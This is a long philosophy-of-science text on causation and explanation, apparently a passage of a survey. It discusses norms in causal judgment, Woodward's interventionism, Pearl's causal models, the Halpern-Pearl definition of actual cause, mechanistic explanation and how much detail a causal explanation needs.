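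Participants then learned which cause someone had cited in a similar case, and had to infer whether it was the normal or the abnormal one. They judged it abnormal if both causes were needed and, less confidently, normal if either was enough. In a second experiment, people who knew whether the cited cause was normal could infer whether both causes had been needed.

Bayes' rule shows how much a listener could learn in this way. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that both causes were needed and that either was enough, and that speakers choose as the participants did. If she hears someone cite the abnormal cause, the probability that both were needed becomes

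$$\frac{0.89}{0.89 + 0.32} \approx 0.74.$$

If she hears the normal cause, the probability that either was enough becomes $0.68/(0.68 + 0.11) \approx 0.86$.

### Norms in what we say and in what we think

On one reading of these findings, norms affect only communication. The spark and the oxygen are equally causes of the fire, but we mention the spark because everybody already knows about the oxygen. This reading fits Lewis's view that all of an event's causes belong to its causal history and that we choose which to talk about. It also implies that norms, such as a department's rules about pens, don't affect what causes what.

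On the other reading, norms affect our judgments about what caused what, before we decide what to tell anyone. The ratings support this reading, because participants already knew all the facts and said how far they agreed that Billy had caused the outcome. They did not have to choose a cause to mention. A defender of the first reading can reply that participants took the question to be whether Billy was worth mentioning, but must then explain why a rule-breaker should be less worth mentioning when either person alone would have been enough to produce the outcome.

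Kirfel and colleagues suggest that the benefits to listeners may help explain the pattern, but those benefits alone cannot explain why people follow this pattern rather than the reverse. Listeners would learn just as much if speakers cited the normal cause when both causes were needed and the abnormal one when either was enough, as long as everyone knew the convention. It seems more likely that speakers already judge causes according to the existing pattern and that listeners take advantage of it.

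Even if norms are part of our concept of a cause, causation itself need not depend on them, because a concept can depend on our interests when the things it applies to do not. Gardeners' preferences determine which plants count as weeds, for example, but not how those plants grow. In the same way, people may call the professor a cause more readily than the assistant, although each of them removed one pen. If causation itself did depend on norms, conflicts between norms would be a problem. When professors are forbidden to take pens but always do, taking one is abnormal by the rule and normal by habit, and it would be odd if the rule and the habit gave the act different powers to empty the desk.

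## How do interventions tell us which causes explain?

An administrator who wanted the receptionist to have a pen could have stopped either the professor or the assistant from taking one, regardless of the department's rules. Manipulability theories of causation start from this practical use of causes. They hold that if one thing causes another, we can change the effect by changing the cause in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, many statisticians and social scientists like this idea, while philosophers have mostly thought it circular or too closely tied to what human beings can do. The American philosopher James Woodward tried to answer both complaints in *Making Things Happen* (2003) and built a theory of explanation on the idea.

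### Why free action is not enough

Earlier philosophers had tried to define causation through human action. In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that *A* causes *B* if bringing about *A* would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about *B*. They argued that this was not circular, because we learn from an early age what it is like to achieve one thing by doing another, before we have any general notion of a cause.

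Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, but nobody can move continental plates. Menzies and Price answered that seismologists can simulate the plates' movement, and that the real plates resemble the simulation in the essential respects. But a small model may leave out processes that matter only at full size. The model resembles the earthquake in the right way only if the same causes operate in both, so Menzies and Price's answer relies on the Notion of causation they were trying to define.

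Free action is also the wrong test. Someone might freely push a barometer's needle down whenever she saw storm clouds. Storms would usually follow, but she would not be causing them.

### What counts as an intervention

Woodward replaced free actions with *interventions*, which are like the manipulations in a well-designed experiment. In simplified form, $I$ is an intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$ if:

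1. $I$ causes $X$ to take some value.
2. While $I$ does so, $X$ no longer depends on its usual causes.
3. $I$ affects $Y$, if at all, only through $X$.
4. $I$ is statistically independent of any cause of $Y$ that acts by a route that does not go through $X$.

A gentle nudge doesn't cut the needle off from its usual causes, because the air pressure still moves it too. Lowering the pressure of the whole atmosphere would move the needle, but it would also affect the weather by a route that bypasses the needle. The woman who watches the clouds violates the independence requirement, because she pushes the needle mostly when the pressure is already low. Medical researchers try to meet the same requirements when they toss a coin to decide who gets a drug and give everyone else an identical dummy pill.

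On Woodward's theory, $X$ causes $Y$ if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ or its probability. An intervention need not be a human action, so a falling branch that jammed the needle could be one.

The conditions mention causes, so the theory can't define causation in non-causal terms, and Woodward doesn't claim that it does. He argues that this circularity is harmless. To tell whether something is an intervention on the needle with respect to storms, we have to know what moves the needle and what else causes storms, but not whether the needle affects storms. We can then learn that from the experiment. Kitcher argued that experimenters need some causal beliefs before they begin, and Woodward can agree. But Woodward's theory doesn't help philosophers who, like Hempel, hoped to clarify causation without using causal notions.

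### Seeing a low reading and setting one

The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to make the idea of an intervention mathematically precise. A *causal model* consists of variables and equations that describe how some depend on others. Factors outside the model fix the values of its *exogenous* variables, and the equations then determine the values of the rest, which are *endogenous*.

Let $L = 1$ if the air pressure is low, $B = 1$ if the barometer reads low and $S = 1$ if there is a storm, with each variable 0 otherwise. Suppose that the pressure is low with probability 0.3, that the barometer tracks it perfectly, and that a storm follows with probability 0.8 if the pressure is low and 0.1 if it is not. Let $V$, a random number between 0 and 1, represent everything else that affects storms. The equations are:

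$$B = L, \qquad S = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L = 1 \text{ and } V < 0.8, \\ 1 & \text{if } L = 0 \text{ and } V < 0.1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In a causal model, $B = L$ means that the pressure determines the reading. Unlike in algebra, we cannot rewrite it as $L = B$, because that would mean that the reading determines the pressure.

Someone who *sees* a low reading can infer that the pressure is low, so for her the probability of a storm is

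$$P(S = 1 \mid B = 1) = 0.8.$$

To represent someone who *sets* the needle low, we replace the equation $B = L$ with $B = 1$ and leave the others alone. Pearl writes this intervention as $do(B = 1)$. The pressure is still low with probability 0.3, so

$$P(S = 1 \mid do(B = 1)) = 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31.$$

This is also the probability of a storm if nobody touches the needle, and it stays the same if someone sets the needle high. The barometer therefore does not cause storms. If we could set the pressure, the probability of a storm would be 0.8 with low pressure and 0.1 with normal pressure, so pressure causes storms.

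If a barometer's falling needle lowered the air pressure, the statistics would be the same, but setting the needle low would raise the probability of a storm to 0.8. Similarly, if a pool player chalks her cue before every hard shot, someone could test whether the chalk matters by wiping it off and seeing whether the ball still goes in.

### Mechanisms that change together

When we replaced one equation, we assumed that the others would stay the same. This assumption is called *modularity*, and it is reasonable for a barometer, since a jammed needle does not alter the weather. In *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007), Nancy Cartwright argues that many causal systems are not modular. In one of her examples, fuel reaches a chamber in a carburettor by two routes, and the shape of the chamber affects how much each contributes. An engineer who reshapes the chamber to alter one contribution will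 also alter the other.

Woodward and Daniel Hausman had defended modularity by arguing that if two equations describe distinct mechanisms, it must be possible in principle to disrupt one without the other. If it isn't, the two equations describe a single mechanism. Woodward can also point out that an intervention only has to set the value of a variable. For example, someone could inject fuel into the chamber without changing the chamber's shape.

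Cartwright can reply that the first argument makes modularity true by definition. We would call the fuel's two routes distinct because the fuel takes different paths, even if no one could alter them separately. The second argument is better, but it assumes that there is a suitably precise way to change the variable. A mechanic who can only reshape the chamber cannot predict the result by replacing one equation.

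### The moon and the tides

The moon causes the tides, although nobody can move it. Woodward requires only a *possible* intervention, but even that may be hard to find. Another massive body could pull the moon out of its orbit, but its gravity would also act on the sea directly, and an intervention must affect the tides only through the moon. Woodward thinks it is enough to have a principled way to work out what would happen if the moon were somewhere else, and Newton's theory provides one.

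But Newton's theory also supplies calculations in the wrong direction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* points out, we can rewrite the equation linking the tides to the moon's pull and calculate how the pull would differ for various "settings" of the tides, but we should not conclude that the tides cause the pull. Hempel's model failed to give the direction of explanation in the flagpole case for the same reason.

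An interventionist could look for the direction of causation in similar cases where people can intervene. For example, engineers can change the tide in an estuary with a barrage, and the moon's pull stays the same. Menzies and Price similarly appeal to simulated earthquakes, but Woodward can say that the cases are alike in their causes, since he did not set out to avoid causal notions. The strategy is less convincing for the very early universe, which was too hot for atoms to exist and so had little in common with any case where we can intervene.

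Some philosophers also want to know what makes claims about interventions true, and propose answers such as the powers of things or laws of nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward thinks an ordinary scientific answer is enough. For example, the theory of gravity explains why a bottle would fall if I let go of it.

### What if things had been different?

Woodward holds that an explanation should show how the explanandum would have been different if the factors it cites had been different. The explanation must include a true causal generalisation and a statement of the actual conditions, which together let us derive the explanandum. The generalisation must also show how the explanandum would change under interventions on those conditions.

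Take the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. Its strength at a distance $r$ is

$$E = \frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0 r},$$

where $\lambda$ is the charge per unit length and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. We can derive this from Coulomb's law, which gives the force between charges, together with the shape of the wire and the distribution of its charge. Hempel would already count the derivation as an explanation. Woodward adds that the same law tells us what would happen if we changed the wire. Doubling its charge would double the field, bending it into a circle would make the field at the centre zero, and flattening it into a very large sheet would make the field nearby almost the same at every distance. Painting the wire would change nothing, so its colour does not belong in the explanation. The same test excludes the pills from the explanation of why John Jones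 is not pregnant.

The generalisation does not have to be a law of nature. Suppose a spring pulls back with a force of 5 newtons when someone stretches it by 10 centimetres. Hooke's law, which makes the force proportional to the extension, correctly implies that the force would be 10 newtons at 20 centimetres. If someone stretches the spring far enough, it breaks and the generalisation no longer holds. Woodward calls a generalisation *invariant* under the interventions for which it continues to hold. Hooke's law is invariant over a limited range, within which it can explain the force. Newton's law of gravity is invariant over a much wider range, although it too fails where the effects of general relativity become important.

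A generalisation can also be invariant under changes in circumstances it does not mention. For example, smoking causes lung cancer in people with different diets. But Woodward's theory requires invariance under at least some interventions on the cause. So "All members of the Greenbury School Board are bald" does not explain Harry Smith's baldness, because electing a man with a full head of hair to the board would not make him bald.

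Since invariance comes in degrees, Woodward can accept explanations in biology and economics that rest on generalisations with exceptions. He can also accept Scriven's explanation of the spilt ink without assuming a hidden law, as long as the ink would have stayed in the bottle if the knee had not hit the table. A generalisation with wider invariance lets us answer more questions about what would have happened, and Woodward connects this with explanatory depth.

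### Does causation depend on which variables we choose?

Sometimes an intervention on a cause makes no overall difference to its effect. The philosopher Germund Hesslow pointed out in 1976 that contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, but also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. Suppose that the risks are as follows:

| Woman | Risk of thrombosis |
|---|---|
| Not on the pill, not pregnant | 1 in 1,000 |
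| Not on the pill, pregnant | 3 in 1,000 |
| On the pill, not pregnant | 2 in 1,000 |

If half the women who do not take the pill become pregnant, their average risk is 2 in 1,000. If none of the women on the pill become pregnant, their risk is also 2 in 1,000. Giving someone the pill therefore leaves her overall risk unchanged. But if we also hold pregnancy fixed, by making sure she does not become pregnant either way, the pill doubles her risk.

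Woodward therefore defines a *direct cause* relative to a set of variables. $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if an intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, or its probability, while we hold every other variable in the set fixed at some value. The pill is a direct cause of thrombosis if the set includes pregnancy, but not if it contains only the pill and thrombosis.

The philosopher Michael Strevens objected that Woodward had made facts about causation depend on a person's perspective. *Interventionism Defended* discusses Woodward's reply, which is roughly that anything that is a cause relative to some suitable set of variables is a cause without qualification. The pill therefore causes thrombosis even if nobody has thought to include pregnancy in a model.

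Woodward's reply removes the dependence on perspective, but it makes causation harder to rule out. One good model can show that the pill causes thrombosis, but no single model can show that it does not, because adding another variable might reveal a hidden route. The reply also needs to limit which variables are suitable, or things that are not causes might count as causes under an artificial choice of variables.

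### Suzy's rock and Billy's rock

Woodward's definition of a direct cause concerns variables, such as smoking and cancer. To explain a particular event, we also need to know its *actual causes*, meaning which of the things that happened caused it. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later if Suzy had not thrown. Lewis's chains of dependence do not help here as they did with the two assassins. Even when Suzy's rock is in the air, the shattering does not depend on it, because Billy's rock is also on its way.

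The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Pearl solve this problem by holding some facts fixed. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gave the definition its current form. A cause is a setting $X = x$ of one or more variables. In a causal model $M$ with exogenous values $u$, it is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if:

1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true.
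2. There are other variables $W$, with actual values $w$, and alternative values $x'$ for $X$, such that
$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi.$$
3. No smaller part of $X = x$ meets these conditions.

The formula means that if we changed $X$ to $x'$ and held $W$ at its actual values, $\varphi$ would be false. If we don't need to hold anything fixed, this is the ordinary test of whether the effect would have happened without the cause.

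To apply the definition to the bottle, we include variables for whether each rock hits it. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy did not throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because Suzy's rock hit and the bottle would have shattered without his throw, whichever facts we hold fixed.

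Earlier versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition also allowed $W$ to take values that it did not actually have. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not shoot, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead. The 2001 version wrongly counts the loading as a cause of the death, because the death would depend on the loading if the second man had shot and the third had not. The current version avoids this result because it lets us hold only actual facts fixed. Halpern does not claim to have proved that his definition is right, and says that one can at best show that a definition is useful.

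### Do we need interventions at all?

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) extends the definition to any theory of when counterfactuals are true, including Lewis's. Roughly, $A$ causes $B$ if both are true and there is some true statement $C$ such that, if $A$ had been false and $C$ still true, $B$ would have been false. $A$ must also contain nothing superfluous. This version can handle causes that the earlier one could not, such as someone having a certain belief.

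We cannot let $C$ be any true statement. If $A$ and $B$ are both true, then so is "$A$ is true or $B$ is false". If we hold that statement fixed and imagine that $A$ is false, then $B$ has to be false too, so anything that happened would be a cause of anything else that happened. Halpern and Pass therefore restrict which statements can serve as $C$, and they are still studying how the choice affects the definition.

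Halpern and Pass also allow reasoning back from effects to causes, which they say people sometimes use when judging causation. If the closest world where Billy does not throw is one where Suzy does not throw either, Billy's throw becomes a cause of the shattering. Similarly, if the barometer had not read low, the pressure would not have been low, and there might have been no storm. The reading could then count as a cause of the storm, although it does not explain it. Halpern and Pass can avoid this result by holding the exogenous variables fixed. But this rules out the same backward reasoning that an intervention rules out by disconnecting the needle from the pressure.

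### The forest fire

Suppose that lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a lit match, and the forest burns down. The wood is so wet that neither would have started a fire alone. Let $L$, $M$ and $F$ equal 1 if there is lightning, a dropped match and a fire, and 0 otherwise. The equation for the fire is

$$F = \min(L, M).$$

If we change either $L$ or $M$ to 0, then $F$ is 0 too, so the lightning and the match are each actual causes of the fire.

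If the wood were dry and either the lightning or the match would have been enough to start the fire, the equation would be $F = \max(L, M)$. Changing only one of them would make no difference, so Halpern counts the two together as the cause, and each only as part of it. This result depends on the choice of variables. Suppose we add a variable for whether the match alone started the fire. It did not, since there was lightning too. If we hold that fact fixed, the fire depends on the lightning, which becomes a cause by itself, and the match is no longer part of any cause. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because the added variable shows which feature of the fire we care about. But the two models describe the same fire, so the difference between their results also makes Strevens's worry about perspective hard to dismiss for actual causes.

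An explanation of the fire also depends on what the person asking already knows. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors gave the example of a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. If you already know about his job, hearing about it does not explain his illness to you. Similarly, *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013) notes that fire does not explain smoke to someone who knows there is a fire. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl therefore defined an explanation relative to what a person considers possible.

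Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, states the current definition. Let $K$ be the set of situations that someone considers possible, where each situation consists of a causal model and values for its exogenous variables. $X = x$ is an explanation of $\varphi$ relative to $K$ if:

1. In every situation in $K$ where $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true, at least one part of $X = x$ is a cause of $\varphi$, either alone or together with other facts.
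2. In every situation in $K$, setting $X$ to $x$ would make $\varphi$ true.
3. No smaller part of $X = x$ meets these two conditions.
4. In at least one situation in $K$, $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true.

The explanation is *nontrivial* if $K$ also contains a situation where $\varphi$ is true and $X = x$ is not. Otherwise, anyone who knows that $\varphi$ is true can already work out that $X = x$. Applied to the forest fire, the definition gives these results:

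| What the person knows beforehand | What explains the fire | Nontrivial? |
|---|---|---|
| A fire needs both | Lightning and match together | No |
| A fire needs both, and there was lightning | The match | No |
| Either is enough | Lightning, or the match | Yes |
| Nothing about whether a fire needs both | Lightning and match together | Yes |

If someone knows that a fire needs both lightning and a match, lightning alone does not explain the fire to her unless she also knows about the match, because otherwise she considers it possible that there was lightning but no match. If she knows that either is enough, lightning explains the fire by itself, although it is then only part of the actual cause. On these definitions, the sufficiency thesis is false, because the lightning that struck the wet forest was a cause of the fire but may not explain it.

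Lewis would object that someone who hears about the lightning has learned something about the fire's causal history, and so has an explanation. Halpern can partly accommodate this, because he allows partial explanations, which meet the conditions in most but not all of the situations the listener considers possible. If she thinks it very likely that someone dropped a match, the lightning may be a good partial explanation.

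The definition also allows $K$ to exclude the actual situation. If an astrologer considers possible only models in which the planets determine the date of Kennedy's death, then the planets explain it relative to those models. Salmon and Kitcher made the same objection to van Fraassen. We could exclude the astrologer's explanation by requiring $K$ to include the actual situation, where the positions of the planets are not even part of a cause of Kennedy's death. We would then have to distinguish what explains an event from what merely seems to explain it to someone with false beliefs.

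### Explanations that help the listener

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) keeps Woodward's idea that explanations convey what depends on what, but drops several of Halpern and Pearl's original conditions. It argues that listeners prefer new information and short explanations because of how useful conversation works, so a definition of explanation need not include these preferences.

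In one of their examples, Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, and she answers that she was in Rome. Bob knows that she would be tanned if she had been in Rome and it was sunny there, or if she had gone to a tanning salon. Before she answers, five combinations of these three conditions are compatible with her tan. Being in Rome is a cause of her tan in only two of them, and it was sunny there in both. If Bob considered the five equally likely, her answer raises his probability that it was sunny in Rome from 0.6 to 1, although she never mentioned the weather.

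Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is by how much it improves the listener's decisions. Suppose a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob already knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether either can cause fires, and he is wondering whether to replace his own thatched roof. "Because the roof was thatched" tells him nothing new except that thatch contributed to the fire. On Halpern's definition, this does not explain the fire to Bob at all, because before he hears it he considers it possible that only the drought mattered, in which case the thatch was not a cause. For Harding and colleagues it can be a good explanation, because it may help Bob decide what to do about his roof.

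Most people who ask "why?" have no such decision to make. For these cases, Harding and colleagues imagine a game in which the listener chooses one variable to change and scores a point if changing it would alter the explanandum. In the barometer model, choosing the pressure scores 0.7 on average, because changing it makes a difference whenever $V$ is at least 0.1 and less than 0.8, while choosing the needle always scores 0.

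Strevens thinks philosophers should look past the way scientists communicate to the explanatory facts themselves, as an astronomer studies the atmosphere to see the stars more clearly. The game partly meets this concern, because the score depends on what would happen under interventions, not on what the listener wants. Someone who learns that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs can't save them now, but she would do better at the game because she would choose to divert the asteroid.

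## How much detail should a causal explanation contain?

A well-run trial can show that a drug helps patients recover without showing what it does inside the body. On Woodward's theory, this result already helps explain why a treated patient got better. Many biologists would call this only the beginning of an explanation, and would say that a good one describes the mechanism by which the drug works. Others reply that details can get in the way, because most make no difference to what we wanted to explain.

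### Entities and activities

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, the first releases molecules that drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing that cell's voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. A complete description of a mechanism specifies, for each stage, the activity that brings about the next.

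This definition mentions no laws. Machamer and colleagues pointed out that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, although biologists use such binding to explain a great deal. They also thought that we learn little from the word "cause" until we replace it with a more specific verb, such as "push", "burn" or "bind". In their view, Salmon's exchanges of conserved quantities left out some of what biologists know about these activities.

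### Earlier causes and present parts

The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. Salmon distinguished two ways of explaining such behaviour. An *etiological* explanation gives earlier causes, such as the touch or the evolution of the worm's nervous system. A *constitutive* explanation describes the parts whose activities make up the behaviour, such as the sensory neurons that respond to the touch and the motor neurons that control the muscles.

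Most philosophers in this debate deny that parts cause the wholes they belong to. Lewis argued that a cause cannot overlap its effect, so saying a whole sentence does not cause someone to say its first half. If this is right, constitutive explanations seem to be exceptions to the necessity thesis, because they explain a process by citing its parts rather than its causes.

Many of the worm's parts have nothing to do with its retreat. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a *mutual manipulability* test for finding the relevant ones. A part's activity is relevant to the behaviour of a whole if:

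1. the part belongs to the whole;
2. some intervention on the part's activity would change the whole's behaviour;
3. some intervention on the whole's behaviour would change the part's activity.

A sensory neuron called ALML passes the test if destroying it stops the worm from backing away and getting the worm to back away makes the neuron fire. Blood flow in the human brain fails the test. It increases in certain regions when people perform mental tasks, but they can still perform the tasks if an experimenter prevents the increase.

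The problem is the third condition, which says that an intervention on the whole must not affect the part except through the whole. The worm's behaviour consists of the activities of its parts, so nobody can change what the worm does without also changing what some of its parts do. As Baumgartner and Casini (2025) explain in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, anything that changes the whole must therefore also affect the parts by a route that does not go through the whole. If wholes do not cause changes in their parts, no intervention can meet the third condition.

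Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, respond by redescribing the experiments. Researchers who seem to intervene on the worm's retreat as a whole really intervene on its input, the touch, and then observe its output, the backward movement. Three results together show that the neuron is relevant:

- When researchers touch the head but block the neuron, the worm does not back away.
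- When they stimulate the neuron directly, the worm backs away.
- When they touch the head and record from the neuron, it fires as the worm backs away.

The neuron must also behave similarly in all three experiments. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes ALML fire faster. Making the neuron fire far too fast can kill it, but brushing the worm cannot. On the new account, a part is relevant if it lies causally between the input and the output.

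Baumgartner and Casini object that this turns constitutive explanation into a kind of causal explanation. They add that touching the worm starts a retreat but does not change how touches generally lead to retreats. That would require rewiring the worm's nervous system. Parts that hold other parts in place are also a problem for the account. Craver and colleagues count a bicycle's bottom bracket, which supports the spindle between the pedals, as part of the mechanism that moves the bicycle. But pedalling has no effect on the bracket, so it is hard to see how the bracket lies causally between the pedalling and the movement.

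Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the new account leaves only causal relations, but she does not think this weakens mechanistic explanations. She thinks their power comes from the methods scientists use to investigate complex causal structures. If she is right, constitutive explanations are not exceptions to the necessity thesis. The approach also fits Lewis's example of Walt, whose antibodies lie causally between his exposure to smallpox and his staying well, although they do not cause his immunity.

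### The nerve impulse

A nerve impulse is a brief change in the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. Sodium ions rush into the cell and raise the voltage, and then potassium ions flow out and lower it again. In 1952 the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of this process in the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Its main equation gives the total current across the membrane:

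$$I = C\frac{dV}{dt} + g_K n^4 (V - V_K) + g_{Na} m^3 h (V - V_{Na}) + g_L (V - V_L).$$

Here $V$ is the voltage and $C$ measures how much charge the membrane stores. The last three terms are the currents of potassium, sodium and a small leak. Each $g$ is how easily the ions cross when nothing blocks them, and $V_K$, $V_{Na}$ and $V_L$ are the voltages at which each current stops. The numbers $n$, $m$ and $h$ lie between 0 and 1 and vary with voltage and time. Potassium crosses about 6 per cent as easily as it could when $n$ is 0.5, and about 66 per cent as easily when $n$ is 0.9.

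Hodgkin and Huxley chose the equations for $n$, $m$ and $h$ to fit their measurements. They could calculate how easily ions would cross the membrane at a given moment, but they did not know what let the ions through. Biologists later found that the ions pass through protein channels that open and close.

Hodgkin and Huxley's model fits Hempel's account of explanation very well, since one can derive the shape of the nerve impulse from laws of physics and chemistry together with facts about the cell. But as Craver points out in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that their model was not an explanation. Craver agrees, and calls the model a "mechanism sketch" because it leaves out how the channels open and close.

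Arnon Levy argues in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* that the Hodgkin-Huxley model leaves out the molecules on purpose. It explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of many small events, whatever the details of each one. The model also meets Woodward's standard, at least partly. Researchers can use it to work out how the impulse would change if the sodium concentration outside the cell were lowered or the sodium current were blocked altogether, but not which change to a channel would block the current.

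### Strevens and the broken window

Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), gives a procedure for deciding which details to leave out. He calls his theory *kairetic*, from a Greek word for a crucial moment. Suppose a boy breaks a window with a rock travelling at 10 metres per second. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory, we would explain the breakage in four steps:

1. List everything that influenced the event according to fundamental physics. The list includes the rock's exact mass and speed, the structure of the glass, the movements of the air and even the faint pull of the moon.
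2. Deduce from these premises that the window broke, in an argument that follows the order of causes and effects.
3. Remove any premise that the deduction does not need. The moon goes, because the window's breaking follows without it.
4. Weaken the remaining premises as far as possible. If the same rock would have broken the glass at any speed above 5 metres per second, replace its exact speed with "more than 5 metres per second".

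The explanation that remains is roughly that a heavy enough rock hit brittle enough glass fast enough. The moon and the air may have affected where some splinters landed, but the fact to be explained is only that the window broke. A physicist who treats the air as perfectly still says something false, but Strevens thinks such simplifications do no harm because they concern only things that made no difference to whether the window broke.

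The second step excludes explanations that run backwards, such as deducing a flagpole's height from its shadow, though Strevens largely relies on intuition to judge when a deduction follows the causal order. His procedure also requires fundamental physics to contain causal influences, so it cannot be applied if Russell was right that physics contains none.

If Strevens's theory is right, "aspirin relieves headaches" is a claim about what explains the relief, and only the influences that physics describes are causes in the strict sense. On the definition thesis, he therefore agrees with Kitcher that most everyday causal claims depend on explanation, but denies that causation itself does.

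### Rocks and sonic booms

The fourth step can go too far. A sonic boom can also break a window, so the deduction still works if we replace "a rock hit the glass" with the weaker premise "a rock or a sonic boom hit the glass". The procedure therefore seems to favour an absurd explanation that lists every possible way to break a window.

Strevens blocks this with a *cohesion* requirement. A premise may cover different causal processes only if they are neighbours at the level of fundamental physics. It may therefore cover rocks moving at slightly different speeds, but not both rocks and sonic booms.

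What counts as a neighbour is not always clear. Strevens says that aircraft wings of different materials and flexibility are close enough to count. But when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's arrives, he seems to have to say that the two throws are not close enough, even if the rocks are identical and follow almost the same path. Otherwise his account would count Billy's throw as a cause of the broken bottle.

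The requirement also counts against some successful explanations. Ecologists use the Lotka-Volterra equations to explain why the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall in cycles:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax - bxy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cxy - dy.$$

Here $x$ is the number of prey, $y$ the number of predators, and the other letters are constants for births, deaths and hunting. The equations can apply to both lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies, which have little in common physically. Strevens concludes that such an explanation is not very deep by itself. It is acceptable if we take for granted that some mechanism makes each population follow the equations, and describing that mechanism would make the explanation deeper.

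The philosopher Angela Potochnik objects that ecologists seem satisfied with the equations as they are. Strevens can reply that when such different animals follow the same pattern, we naturally want to know why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with him, but doubts that the answer must always be a similarity at the level of fundamental physics.

### Scarlet or red?

In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo defended leaving out detail without appealing to fundamental physics. He imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. Saying that she pecked because it was scarlet is too specific, since she would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, while saying that she pecked because it was coloured is too general, since she would have ignored a blue one. Yablo held that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, including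 what the effect required and nothing more. By this standard, she pecked because the triangle was red.

But which answer is proportional depends on what we are explaining. If the pigeon pecks harder at brighter reds, we may need to mention scarlet to explain how hard she pecked.

The philosopher Elliott Sober suggested that naming the particular carcinogens in smoke would explain lung cancer more deeply than naming smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that any one carcinogen makes a difference to only some cases, while smoking makes a difference to most. Smoking therefore better explains why the disease is common, though the carcinogen that damaged a single patient's lungs may better explain her case.

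### Depth without smaller parts

In 2003 Hitchcock and Woodward proposed to measure an explanation's depth by how widely invariant its generalisation is. Galileo's law says that a body falling from rest reaches a speed of $v = gt$ after time $t$, where $g$ is about 9.8 metres per second squared. Newton's theory shows what $g$ depends on:

$$g = \frac{GM}{r^2},$$

where $M$ is the earth's mass and $r$ is the distance from its centre. If we doubled that distance, $g$ would fall to about 2.5. Newton's explanation is deeper because it answers questions like this one, although it describes no smaller parts or hidden mechanism.

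A law can also cover more cases without being deeper. For example, we learn nothing new about the pressure of a gas by joining Galileo's law to Boyle's. If biologists discovered that a neural circuit in one kind of animal also occurs in many others, Woodward would say that their explanation of the original circuit had not become deeper. Kitcher would presumably disagree, since the same pattern of argument would now yield more conclusions.

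Critics object that Hitchcock and Woodward's standard always favours the most detailed explanation, because someone who knows about the molecules of a gas can answer more questions than someone who knows only its temperature and volume. Woodward replies that some details become irrelevant once we know the large-scale facts. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, and almost any arrangement of them with the same temperature and volume produces nearly the same pressure. Knowing the exact arrangement would therefore add almost nothing to an explanation of the pressure.

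### Detail about what?

Craver and David Kaplan argue in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that only *relevant* detail improves an explanation, and that what is relevant depends on the explanandum, which they state as a contrast, much as Lipton did. Craver's critics often take him to believe that more detail always makes an explanation better, but he denies this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*.

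*Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) gives the example of a woman who heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. It helps explain why the balloon popped, without any mention of molecules. But it cannot explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely. Explaining that requires some detail about the molecules, though not all of it.

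This resolves much of the dispute about Hodgkin and Huxley. Their model explains well why the voltage rises and then falls, which is the question Levy has in mind. Craver's complaint applies when we ask why the membrane lets sodium through at some voltages and not at others, because the model only describes that behavior.

But fixing the explanandum does not settle how much detail the explanation should contain. Mechanists generally think that a theory of moving molecules explains the behaviour of a gas better than the gas law does. They seldom ask for the exact forces between the molecules, though these also make some difference to how the gas behaves. If everything that makes a difference is relevant, the forces belong in the explanation. But if we describe the behaviour roughly enough to leave them out, we may not need the molecules either, since temperature and volume would be enough.

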